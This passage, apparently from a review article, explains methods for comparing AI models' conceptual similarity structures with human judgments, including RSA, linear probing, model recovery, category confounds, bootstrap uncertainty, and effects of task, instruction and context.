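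A high matching rate is strong evidence that two maps share detailed structure, but a low one is harder to interpret, because matching a dog to a wolf counts as a failure just like matching it to a teapot. The method also needs items with distinctive distances. In the square with the four items, swapping the mouse with the elephant and the scooter with the bus leaves every distance the same, so unsupervised alignment would do no better than chance even if the model's map were identical to people's.

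### When scores disagree

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared RSA with unsupervised alignment on 93 colours. They had ratings of how similar the colours are from 426 people with typical colour vision, and they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings too, giving each colour as a text code. For comparison, they calculated distances in RGB and LAB, two standard systems for describing colours with three numbers:

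| Compared with people | RSA | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB scores higher than GPT-3.5 under RSA but matches fewer colours correctly (4 against 11). This difference in matches would be weak evidence by itself, but GPT-3.5's wrong matches, unlike LAB's, tended to be between similar colours. GPT-4 and LAB have similar RSA scores but very different numbers of correct matches, which suggests that the RSA scores don't reflect a large difference in the details.

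A low matching rate doesn't mean a system is unlike a human, though. When Kawakita and colleagues compared people with typical colour vision to 257 people with red-green colour blindness, the correlation was 0.57 and only 7.5% of the colours matched.

Two versions of the same score can also rank models differently. In Avitan and Golan's tests, the image classifier ResNet-50 had a zero-shot accuracy of 45.7%, compared with 38.8% for the self-supervised model SimCLR. After linear probing, which fits a transformation of the embeddings to human judgments, SimCLR was slightly ahead, at 56.9% against 55.6%. SimCLR's embeddings contained information that predicts human judgments, but that information had too little weight in the similarities computed before probing.

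Demircan and colleagues found a similar reversal with models trained on the same set of pictures. Models trained only on the images had a higher CKA with a concept space derived from human judgments than models trained on images and text. But the image-text models better predicted people's choices in the learning tasks.

### Figurative language: similar ratings, different structure

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared a direct measure of agreement with RSA on 240 sentences. The sentences were conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny or sarcastic, or used Gen Z slang. Half were altered versions that lacked the relevant trait, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". Each of 211 students rated about 32 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic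 or concerning. Four language models rated all the sentences on the same questions.

For the direct measure, Bollepally and colleagues averaged the ratings of all sentences of one kind, which gave 40 averages, one for each question. They then correlated the human averages with the model's. For RSA, they treated the 40 ratings of each sentence as its coordinates, calculated the distances between sentences, and correlated the human distances with the model's. The overall results with the same instructions that people received were:

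| Model | Average ratings | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Three of the four models agreed with people less under RSA than on average ratings, and the fourth, Llama, agreed more. Gemma and Mistral tied on average ratings but differed clearly under RSA. With a stricter prompt, Llama's RSA score fell to 0.19, while the other models' scores changed by at most 0.04. Larger models weren't consistently better. Across three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, the RSA score for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31, although the largest model did better than the middle one on sarcasm and slang.

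Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar outputs may come from different representations. Their results show that a model can reproduce people's average ratings without reproducing which sentences people treat as alike. But both scores come from the models' ratings, so they can't be used to tell whether the activations differ too. Some of the drop in agreement between average ratings and sentence similarities may also be due to noise, because averaging over many sentences cancels out errors that remain in the distances between single sentences.

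The human baseline doesn't settle how large the gap is. Bollepally and colleagues split the participants into two random groups and calculated RSA between them, but they report correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. They also treat this baseline as an upper bound, which isn't quite right. If two half-samples correlate at 0.80, the standard correction for sample size puts the reliability of the full sample at

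2 × 0.80 / (1 + 0.80) = 0.89,

and a model that knew the true averages could reach √0.89, or 0.94.

### Choosing a score

The best score depends on what researchers want to know:

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Does the model make the choices that people make? | Odd-one-out accuracy, next to the noise ceiling |
| Does it predict how people's answers are divided? | McFadden's R² |
| Does it rank similarities as people do? | RSA, overall and within categories |
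| Which items does it put in the wrong place? | Procrustes alignment |
| Do two embeddings share their main distinctions? | CKA |
| Is the detailed structure alike enough to identify single items? | Unsupervised alignment |

RSA within categories is a good addition to most comparisons of concepts because it is easy to calculate and reveals a common weakness of overall scores.

### How certain is a score?

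A score would change somewhat with other participants or other items. Researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate how much. They draw a new sample from their data, allowing repeats, and calculate the score again. After doing this thousands of times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If researchers resample only people, the range shows how the score might change if other participants judged the same items. But most studies make claims about concepts in general, so the items are a sample too, and the bootstrap should resample both. This matters most for small sets of items. With four items, there are only 24 ways to pair the model's items with people's, so even a perfect RSA score would come up by chance about 4% of the time.

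For RSA, researchers should resample whole objects instead of pairs, because each object appears in many pairs. If a model's representation of a canoe is wrong, every pair with the canoe is affected. Treating the 1.7 million pairs of THINGS objects as independent would give a margin of error of about ±0.0015 on a correlation, which is far too small. Hebart and colleagues resampled rows and columns of the similarity matrix together, so that each object kept all its pairs, and repeated this 100,000 times.

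Measuring accuracy on triplets precisely also takes a lot of data. At around 60% accuracy, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points with 1,000 independent triplets, and reducing it to ±1 point takes about 9,200. Triplets that share images aren't fully independent, so the real margins are wider. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues put the ceiling at 67.2% ±1.0 points, and that uncertainty alone means the normalized score for an accuracy of 61.7% could be anywhere from 81% to 86%.

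To compare two models, researchers should score both on each new sample and look at the difference, since a hard set of items lowers both scores. They also need a stricter threshold when they compare many models. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so at the usual 5% level, about ten pairs would seem to differ even if all the models were equally good. Avitan and Golan corrected for this, and after the most flexible fitting, no model was significantly better than all the others.

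## Checking that a high score means what it seems to mean

A model can score well because researchers fitted it to human judgments, or because the items fall into categories that almost any system would tell apart. In both cases, the agreement is weak evidence that the model organizes concepts as people do.

### Linear probing

Linear probing multiplies a model's embeddings by a table of numbers, W, chosen so that the resulting similarities predict people's choices. The similarity of pictures i and j becomes

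S_ij = (W x_i) · (W x_j)

where x is a picture's original embedding. The softmax rule then turns the similarities in a triplet into probabilities. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues look for the W that minimizes

− (1/n) Σ log P(the person's choice) + λ ‖W‖²

This has the same form as the SPoSE objective, but here the penalty is on large entries in W.

In the invented example with the dog, canoe and horse cart, doubling the weight of the animal dimension changed the odd one out from the dog to the canoe. Fitting W can change a model's answer in the same way.

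Nosofsky's attention weights only stretch or shrink each dimension, but a full W can also mix dimensions. One version of CLIP represents each picture with 1,024 numbers, so its W has about 1.05 million entries, which is enough to memorize a great deal about 1,854 pictures.

The penalty above limits this freedom, but a very large λ shrinks W towards zero, which makes all pictures equally similar and reduces the model's predictions to chance. Avitan and Golan instead penalize differences between W and a table that scales every dimension equally. A large λ then brings the similarities back to the model's original ones, which are a more sensible starting point.

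The other safeguard is to test W on new pictures. New triplets aren't enough, because fitting can tune W to one photograph of a canoe, and W will then also do well on new triplets that include that photograph. Both studies therefore test W only on triplets of pictures that weren't used to fit it.

Avitan and Golan tested 20 vision models on the THINGS judgments with different limits on W. Averaging their scores shows what fitting does:

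| What W can do | Mean accuracy | Gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
| Stretch or shrink each dimension | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
| Combine all dimensions into 30 new ones | 55.7% | 8.2 points |
| Any linear transformation | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

Fitting raised the scores by about 12 points and roughly halved the gap between the best and worst models.

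### Does the right model win?

Nobody knows which model is closest to the human mind, so human data can't show whether the model with the best fitted score is the right one. Avitan and Golan got around this with model recovery, which uses simulated data from a known model:

1. They fitted each of the 20 models to 4.5 million human judgments.
2. They adjusted how random each fitted model's choices were, so that its answers were about as consistent as people's.
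3. They picked one model and drew synthetic answers from it for new triplets, one answer per triplet.
4. They fitted all 20 models to these answers from scratch, including the one that had produced them.
5. They checked which model best predicted the synthetic answers for held-out pictures.

The simulations used each of the 20 models as the source with 30 random samples of triplets, which made 600 simulations for each amount of data. The source model won in under 20% of simulations with a few thousand triplets, under half with about 100,000, and under 80% even with 4.2 million. Random guessing would pick the source model 5% of the time.

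One version of CLIP often mistakenly got the highest score on data that other models had produced. It also has the highest fitted score on the human data, 59.6%, but this is weak evidence that it is the most human-like of the 20 models, because it tends to score highest even when another model is the right answer.

Giving every model the same number of dimensions didn't help, so differences in the size of W don't explain the failures. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, recovery levelled off at around 70%. Even identifying how the true model had been trained (with category labels, without labels, or with pictures and text) succeeded only 73.7% of the time.

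Avitan and Golan link the failures mainly to two properties of the models. The first is how far fitting shifted a model's geometry, the distances between pictures in its embedding. Before fitting, different models' distances typically correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting moved all the models towards the human map, and therefore towards one another. When a model had shifted a lot, other models could predict its synthetic answers more easily, probably because those answers reflected the fitting more than the model's original embeddings.

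The second is high effective dimensionality, a measure of how many dimensions carry much of the variation between pictures:

ED = (Σ v_k)² / Σ v_k²

Here v_k is the variance along dimension k. Ten dimensions with equal variance give an ED of 10, but the ED is close to 1 if one of them has nearly all the variance. After fitting, the ED was 16 for the version of CLIP that won too often and 137 for Barlow Twins, a self-supervised model. Models with a higher ED after fitting were harder to recover. Both links come from a regression across the simulations, so they are associations and may not be the full explanation.

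Restricting W makes the true model easier to identify, but it also makes all the models worse at predicting people. Avitan and Golan found this trade-off at every level of flexibility they tried. Researchers who only need good predictions can fit W without restrictions, but those who want to know which model works most like a person shouldn't choose a method by its accuracy alone.

The exact recovery rates apply only to these models and this task. Comparisons with people are probably harder, because the human mind isn't one of the candidate models.

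Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, found a similar problem in simulated brain data. They compared a true model with a rival that shared some of its features. Reweighting the features improved the fit of both models but didn't consistently make the true one easier to identify. In simpler simulations, regression, which fits weights, identified the true model more often than RSA without fitting in some cases and less often in others.

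### The case for fitting

Fitting a model is still reasonable, because people weight features differently on different occasions. A model with one fixed set of weights is therefore at a disadvantage even if it has the right features.

A model can also get a lower zero-shot score merely because its dimensions are scaled differently. Training a classifier doesn't require the size of each dimension to match its importance in similarity judgments. In the worked example, the doubling changes the model's answer but not its information about animals and vehicles. Avitan and Golan themselves think that a model is unlikely to match people fully without any fitting, even if it processes pictures much as people do.

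The best evidence for fitting comes from Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues. They fitted W to the THINGS judgments, then applied it to two other datasets, in which people had arranged 118 and 144 pictures on a screen. Agreement with people improved substantially on both, so W had captured something about how people judge similarity that holds across tasks and pictures.

But a higher score after fitting doesn't show that the underlying model is the right one, since fitting can improve very different models. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) found the same thing with brain data in a study of nine vision networks, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*. Studies should report both fitted and zero-shot scores, because a fitted score is best read as a measure of whether a model contains the information behind people's judgments,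 and a zero-shot score as a measure of whether the model already gives that information the right weight.

### The category confound

A high RSA score can be misleading even without any fitting. Suppose a study uses 15 tools and 15 reptiles. Of the 435 possible pairs, 225 combine a tool with a reptile, and the other 210 are within a category. People will rate most pairs within a category as more similar than most mixed pairs, so a system that only separates tools from reptiles already correlates well with their ratings.

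A system can correlate strongly with people's similarity judgments even if it separates only broad categories and treats a hammer and a saw as identical. Suppose half the pairs are within a category, and people's similarities average 0.6 for those pairs and 0.2 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group. Whether a pair shares a category then accounts for 64% of the variance in the similarities. A system that gives every within-category pair a 1 and every other pair a 0 would therefore have a Pearson correlation with people of √0.64, or 0.80.

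A more realistic model might have the same averages and spread as people, but an order within each category that is unrelated to theirs. Its correlation with people's judgments would be 0.64, which many readers would take as substantial agreement.

Cox, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space*, tested this with a similarity matrix built from property norms for 100 items, half of them animate. One underlying dimension, which mostly separated animate from inanimate things, explained 81% of the variation. The next two explained about 4% each and captured finer differences among animals and among objects.

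Cox and colleagues simulated brain signals that carried different parts of this structure, mixed them with uninformative signals and added noise. Signals that carried only the distinction between animate and inanimate correlated with the full matrix at least as strongly as signals that carried all three dimensions. Signals that carried only the second or third dimension correlated weakly with it, and the correlation fell to zero as the noise increased, even though these signals did carry real information.

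Noise kept the rich signals from doing better than the crude ones. Each simulation had 12 informative signals. When all 12 carried the same distinction, much of the noise cancelled out, but when they were split across three dimensions, each dimension had only four, so less of the noise cancelled out. RSA can therefore give a crude system a high score and fail to detect a subtle one.

### High scores from different features

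*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same two systems can look alike or different depending on the items used to compare them. It compares two simple systems, one that measures similarity by the distance between points and one that measures it by the angle between them, as cosine similarity does. The systems agreed closely on clusters of points around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin. They agreed much less on clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are just as far apart but lie in the same direction.

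Dujmović and colleagues then trained networks to sort photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. One network learned from ordinary photographs. Others learned from copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. These networks relied entirely on the pixel, and without it they did little better than guessing.

In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the ordinary network's similarities. If that network represented dogs and cats similarly, their pixels were close together. The RSA score between the pixel network and the ordinary one was nearly as high as the score between two ordinary networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's similarities. The researchers found a similar result when they used a small patch instead of a pixel and compared networks with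 activity in the visual cortex of macaques.

These positions were tailor-made, so one could object that similar ones would not occur by accident. In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues therefore based the positions only on the hierarchy of the categories. They put the pixels for animate things close together, with those for faces closer to one another than to those for bodies. The resulting network matched activity in the human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

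This is the category confound again, and it is the most worrying of the results. Dogs and cats are more alike than dogs and ships in shape, colour, texture and much else, so two systems that use different features can easily arrive at the same broad similarities.

Dujmović and colleagues showed that such confounds can produce high scores and plausibly do so in common datasets. They didn't show that a confound explains any published result. They compared networks with one another and with brain activity rather than with similarity judgments, but the problem applies to any two similarity matrices.

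### Replies to the critics

One could reply that the pattern of similarities is the representation. Some philosophers hold that a mental state gets its content from its relations to other states, not from its link to things in the world. On this view, two systems with the same similarities have the same representations by definition, whatever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the similarities depend on which pictures are tested, and that psychologists usually want to know which features a system uses. Their answer is fair, but researchers who only want to know whether two systems group things alike can still use RSA.

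Dujmović and colleagues still recommend RSA for testing explicit hypotheses, for example by comparing brain data with a matrix based only on the brightness of the pictures. They object to inferring from a high score that two complex systems share a mechanism.

Other replies address a broader article by Bowers and colleagues about the failures of neural networks as models of human vision. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) responds that networks perform real visual tasks and make testable predictions for any picture, and that the failures of particular models lead to better ones. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, 2023) objects both to exaggerated claims for networks and to the pessimism of Bowers and colleagues. These are reasonable defences of the research programme, but they don't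 make a high RSA score better evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Low scores from the same information

The opposite mistake is possible too. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four artificial neurons that respond to directions. Their preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart, and each neuron responds less the further a stimulus is from its preferred direction.

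Suppose the stimuli point up, right, down and left. If the neurons' preferred directions are the same four, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the similarity between any two different stimuli is 0. If the preferred directions are all turned by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons equally, and neighbouring stimuli have a similarity of 0.5 because they share a neuron. The direction of a stimulus can be read off perfectly in both cases, but the similarity matrices differ.

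This depends on all directions being equally important. If a task gives a special role to up and down, the two arrangements may no longer be equivalent. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) reach a similar conclusion for simple linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They conclude that RSA reliably reflects what a network computes only when constraints on the network allow only one similarity matrix.

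The difficulty of a feature can also distort the score. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained many small networks to output two features each. Networks trained on the same features should have been the most alike, but the scores only partly followed this pattern, because networks represent some features much more strongly than others. A low RSA score therefore shows that two systems arrange items differently, but they may still have the same information and use it in the same way.

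### Checks that help

The easiest check is to compare a model's score with that of a simple baseline. In the example with tools and reptiles, a baseline that uses only the category gets a correlation of 0.80, so a score of 0.75 doesn't show that a model captures anything finer. Researchers can build similar baselines from colour, size or outline. But a model that fails to beat a baseline may still have finer structure. In Cox and colleagues' simulations, the signals with all three dimensions did no better than the crude ones.

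Within-category scores measure the finer structure. The model whose order within each category is unrelated to people's would score 0.64 overall but about zero among the reptiles. But there are only 105 pairs of reptiles, and people's similarity judgments vary less among them, so noise affects the score more. Researchers should compare the score with how well two groups of people agree on the same pairs.

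Controlled changes to the pictures can reveal which features a system uses. Removing the pixel made the pixel networks' scores fall sharply, which showed that the networks relied on it. With natural photographs, researchers could change an object's texture while keeping its shape, and see whether people's and the model's similarities change in the same way. But photographs contain far too many features to test them all.

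Dujmović and colleagues, like Avitan and Golan, recommend choosing between models by testing them on stimuli about which they disagree. Suppose that two models give the same answer on 90% of random triplets. On the rest, one matches people 60% of the time and the other 30%. Their overall accuracies differ by only 3 percentage points, and nine out of ten judgments don't help to show which model is better. If people judge only the disputed triplets, the difference is 30 points. This check can rank the models, but accuracy on disputed triplets doesn't measure how well a model matches people in general.

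Researchers should test model recovery before the real comparison, using the same candidate models, fitting method and planned number of judgments. Avitan and Golan's main set of 10,800 simulations would take nine to ten days on eight graphics processors, but it covers 18 different amounts of data. At the same average speed, simulating one amount would take about half a day. If the true model wins only half the time, researchers can collect more judgments, choose more revealing triplets or restrict W. If none of these helps enough, they should report which models they can't tell apart instead of naming a winner.

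## How results change with the task, the instruction and the context

Every agreement score comes from a particular task and set of instructions. People's similarity judgments change with both, so a change in a model's judgments doesn't by itself show that the model differs from people. If the question switches from which objects are alike in size to which are the same kind of thing, the answers should differ. But if only the format changes, for example from choosing between two words to rating pairs on a scale, the answers should still imply roughly the same similarities.

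### Three tasks with the same 30 concepts

Suresh and colleagues tested the effect of format in 2023, in the study for which GPT-3 listed the properties of tools, reptiles and amphibians. They made three maps of the 30 concepts from human data:

- The property lists came from the Leuven norms, in Dutch, from Belgium. A property counted as true if at least one of the four raters had accepted it.
- For the reference triplets, 18 workers in an American online study made 200 judgments each, in English.
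- For the pair ratings, ten workers rated all 435 pairs from 1 ("extremely dissimilar") to 7 ("extremely similar"), also in English.

GPT-3 then did the same three tasks. Suresh and colleagues compared the maps using squared Procrustes correlations, which give the share of the variation in one map that another accounts for after the best fit:

| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Property lists and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
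| Property lists and pair ratings | 0.84 | Under 0.5 |
| Triplets and pair ratings | 0.72 | Under 0.5 |

The human maps agreed well despite differences in language and country. Their lowest agreement was between the two tasks in English, so the format probably mattered more than the language.

GPT-3's agreement with people depended heavily on the task:

| GPT-3's task | Human property lists | Human triplets | Human pair ratings |
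|---|---|---|---|
| Property lists, after verification | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Pair ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

For the same model and the same concepts, the result could range from 0.14 to 0.89 depending on which single task the model did and which one people did. GPT-3's property lists matched people's pair ratings better than people's own triplet judgments did.

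Two Google models, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2, did both the triplet task and the pair-rating task. FLAN-T5's pair ratings didn't reliably separate the tools from the animals. When asked whether an alligator or a spanner was more similar to a shovel, both models chose the alligator. When FLAN-UL2 had to choose between a caiman and a crocodile, it answered "dangerous" instead of naming either animal.

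Suresh and colleagues also had some models reason step by step before answering. This brought the models' maps closer to people's. It improved the agreement among a model's own maps in only some cases, and that agreement never reached the level found among people's maps.

No one seems to have directly rerun all three tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest study is *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), which gave 77 open models reference triplets of 128 concepts from THINGS. Models with instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) matched people's judgments better than models without it. But each model did only one task, so the results can't show whether newer models give the same map in different tasks.

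### Why did GPT-3's maps disagree?

Suresh and colleagues suggest that language models may lack a stable structure of concepts. In their account, people have a conceptual core that stays much the same across tasks, but a language model computes each word's embedding from the surrounding text. The word may therefore have no meaning apart from its context, and a new prompt may produce a new structure.

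Later work on activations counts against the strongest version of this claim. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of objects from THINGS and had it name each object. Each prompt began with up to 120 examples of other descriptions paired with their words. The researchers computed a similarity matrix from the model's activations for each number of examples and compared it with the matrix for 120. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24, so the similarities stabilized once the model had enough context.

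Llama's internal similarity structure was stable across different examples, but the task was the same throughout. Xu and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't necessarily use this structure when it generates ordinary text.

Poor prompts could produce such answers. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy can vary widely with the prompt's wording, even though different prompt styles share an internal representation of the task. The question format also matters. Yes-or-no questions about properties worked well for GPT-3, and Suresh and colleagues later used true-or-false questions successfully to build NOVA. To rate pairs from 1 to 7, a model must use the scale consistently across hundreds of separate prompts.

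Yet pair ratings sometimes match human judgments. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports GPT-3's similarity ratings for pairs of musical pitches. The ratings fell as the interval between the two notes grew but rose again at an octave, as people's do.

Random variation in the answers can also reduce agreement between tasks. If two tasks measure exactly the same structure, the highest correlation to expect between them is

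r_max = √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

where a task's reliability is the correlation between two runs of it. For *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five models rated 766 words on ten dimensions, five times each with identical prompts. The correlation between runs was 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.89 across the models. With a reliability of 0.80 in both tasks, r_max is 0.80, and its square is 0.64. A model with one perfectly stable structure would then score 0.64 instead of 1.

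This is only a rough guide to GPT-3, because the tasks were different, but it shows that a figure of 0.72 needn't mean the property lists and the triplets reflect different structures. The comparison also favoured people in the pair ratings, because averaging over ten raters gave a reliability of 0.98, while GPT-3 apparently rated each pair just once.

The choice of concepts may have made the human maps look more consistent than they are. Tools and reptiles are easy to tell apart, and the human triplets and pair ratings showed little structure within either group. If the gap between the two groups makes up 90% of the variation in each of two maps, the Procrustes correlation between the maps is at least 0.90, and its square at least 0.81, even when the arrangements within the groups have nothing in common. The category confound could therefore account for much of the human agreement.

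The easy distinction can't explain why GPT-3 did worse, because it was available to the model too. There is also evidence that people are consistent when the items are more varied. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), 63 people judged the similarity of 100 natural scenes, both as photographs and as written captions. The two sets of judgments had a common structure.

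But people aren't consistent in every domain. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), which its authors have since updated with newer models, compared people with eight models on 15 emotions. Participants rated 270 imagined situations on 17 dimensions, such as how pleasant a situation was or how much effort it took. In a separate task, they ranked the dimensions by how well each distinguishes two emotions. The researchers then checked whether the highly ranked dimensions were the ones that separated the emotions in the ratings. The average correlation was only 0.06 for people but up to 0.55 for the models, with Gemini 3.7 Flash scoring highest.

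This reverses the result for tools and reptiles. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, since people may judge emotions sensibly without knowing which dimensions they rely on. The human data were also noisy, with an average of only 3.7 ratings per question. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat agreement across tasks as a general sign of human concepts.

GPT-3's worst figures are most likely due to poor measurement. Its pair ratings agreed poorly with almost everything, while its property lists and triplets agreed fairly well with each other and with all three human maps. But even without the pair ratings, GPT-3's figure is 0.72, compared with 0.96 for people. The study doesn't show how much of that gap comes from noise and how much from a less stable structure.

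### Judging by size or by kind

Changing the instruction should change the map, so it requires a different test. This test checks whether a model's map changes in the same way as people's.

Studdiford and colleagues studied this with their 46 round objects. The artifacts and the plants covered about the same range of sizes, so knowing an object's kind did not help predict its size. People judged reference triplets by size or by kind, which gave two human maps, one for size and one for kind. Three models from 2024 judged triplets after being told to use size, told to use kind, or asked only which item was most similar.

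With the neutral question, the models favoured kind. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B did far better than guessing when kind determined the right answer, but no better than guessing when size did. The researchers report Procrustes correlations with the human maps, and squaring these gives R², the share of the variation in a human map that the model's map explains:

| Model | Kind, neutral question | Kind, told to use kind | Size, neutral question | Size, told to use size |
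|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

Telling the models to judge by size clearly helped only the largest one. Qwen's map was less like the human size map with the instruction than without it, although with 46 objects this drop could be due to chance. Adding fifteen worked examples to the prompt didn't help with size either, and R² with these examples was between 0.02 and 0.20.

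The vision-language models that Song and colleagues tested had a similar default, since shape outweighed colour even when the question was about colour.

Studdiford and colleagues also tried to steer the models by editing their activations, which doesn't require an instruction. They used three methods:

- For a task vector, they ran the model on a series of triplets already answered by size or by kind, copied its activations at the last token, and pasted them into a run with a single new triplet.
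- For a difference in means, they subtracted the activations for one kind of series from those for the other, and added the result to the activations for a new triplet.
- A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They found the feature that was most active for size or for kind and boosted it.

Instructions and worked examples gave more correct answers than any of these edits, for both size and kind. They also gave maps closer to the human ones for kind, where the edits gave an R² between 0.07 and 0.44. For size, neither approach was clearly better. The autoencoder, which the researchers could test only on Gemma 2 9B, reached an R² of 0.31, about the same as the instruction.

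Some methods matched human accuracy without producing a humanlike map. A correct answer to a triplet requires only the right order of two distances, while the map also reflects which comparisons are nearly tied and how much the kind of object still matters. If people who judge by size still place an orange slightly nearer to a grapefruit than to a ball of the same size, a model that uses only diameter will answer most triplets correctly but have a different map.

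Xu and colleagues used Llama's activations to predict people's ratings of things on particular scales, such as how fast different animals are. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and scale, with a median of 0.82. A larger model's activations therefore contain information about many properties, even if smaller models don't use it as people do when they answer. The size results don't show that language models in general have little information about size. They are reliable evidence about three fairly small models, but they may not hold for current ones.

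### A formula for similarity in context

Context can change which properties matter even when the instruction stays the same. In the example with the deer, the context picture seemed to make the animals in the other pictures count for more. Born and colleagues calculated context-dependent similarities in three steps:

1. A vision model produces an embedding of each picture. A linear transformation, the same in every context, adjusts the embedding, which is then scaled to a length of 1. Call the result x.
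2. A single-layer network turns the embedding of the context picture c into a table of weights, B_c, with 16 or 32 rows.
3. The table multiplies the embeddings of both pictures, and the dot product of the results is their similarity:

s(i, j | c) = (B_c x_i) · (B_c x_j)

Directions in the embedding that B_c weights more heavily have more influence on the similarity. If B_c left every embedding unchanged, the formula would give the ordinary cosine similarity. Unlike Nosofsky's attention weights, B_c can stretch the space in any direction. Born and colleagues note that human attention seems more restricted.

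To see the effect, take the first invented coordinates for the dog, the canoe and the horse cart, and scale each to a length of 1. Suppose that the deer produces a B_c that doubles the animal coordinate and leaves the vehicle coordinate alone. The softmax rule then gives these probabilities:

| Odd one out | Similarity of the other two, no context | Probability | Similarity of the other two, with the deer | Probability |
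|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.83 | 45.6% | 0.83 | 18.4% |
| Canoe | 0.55 | 34.6% | 2.22 | 73.6% |
| Cart | 0 | 19.8% | 0 | 8.0% |

Doubling the animal coordinate in both pictures quadruples the similarity between the dog and the cart, so the canoe becomes the most likely odd one out.

Born and colleagues fitted the transformation and the network to about a million human choices, with penalties for moving far from the original similarities. They used three vision models, each in its original version and in a version that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues had already trained to match human judgments. On new trials, the accuracies were:

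| Vision model | Unfitted | Fitted, no context | Fitted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Born and colleagues describe the gain from context as up to 15%, which is a relative figure. The human-aligned SigLIP, for example, rose from 59.5% to 68.5%, which is 9 percentage points, or 15% of 59.5. The original versions of SigLIP and ViT gained about 17% by the same measure.

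The gain is large, but the way the researchers built the triplets may explain part of it. The odd one out in each triplet is simply the picture that the participant did not choose as similar to the context picture, so a model can find it by looking for the picture least like the deer, without working out how similar the three pictures are to one another. The formula allows this shortcut. If B_c had a single row containing the deer's own embedding, the similarity of two pictures would be

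s(i, j | c) = (c · x_i) × (c · x_j)

As long as the dot products are positive, this is largest for the two pictures most like the deer. The results show that the context picture helps predict people's choices, but they are weaker evidence that it changes how people compare the other pictures. A better test would have people judge the same triplets with and without a context picture.

Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, collected people's similarity ratings of medical pathology images and household items in different contexts, then trained vision models on the ratings. According to their conference abstract, the models' performance differed widely between contexts, and performance alone may be a poor measure of alignment. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If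 the effect holds up, two teams could train the same model on judgments of the same pictures and get quite different results because they set up the rating task differently.

The order of the items can also act as context, as Tversky showed with pairs of countries. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) tested eight models on country pairs in both orders, using several temperatures and prompt styles. Only GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B had statistically significant order effects in the same direction as people. A study that averages over both orders would miss this difference between the models.

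### How many tasks a claim needs

A score from one task can support a claim about that task, with the items and instructions it used. GPT-3's score of 0.89 is good evidence that its verified property lists organized 30 concepts much as people's lists did. It is weak evidence about GPT-3's pair ratings, and it doesn't show agreement with a single human concept space that applies across tasks.

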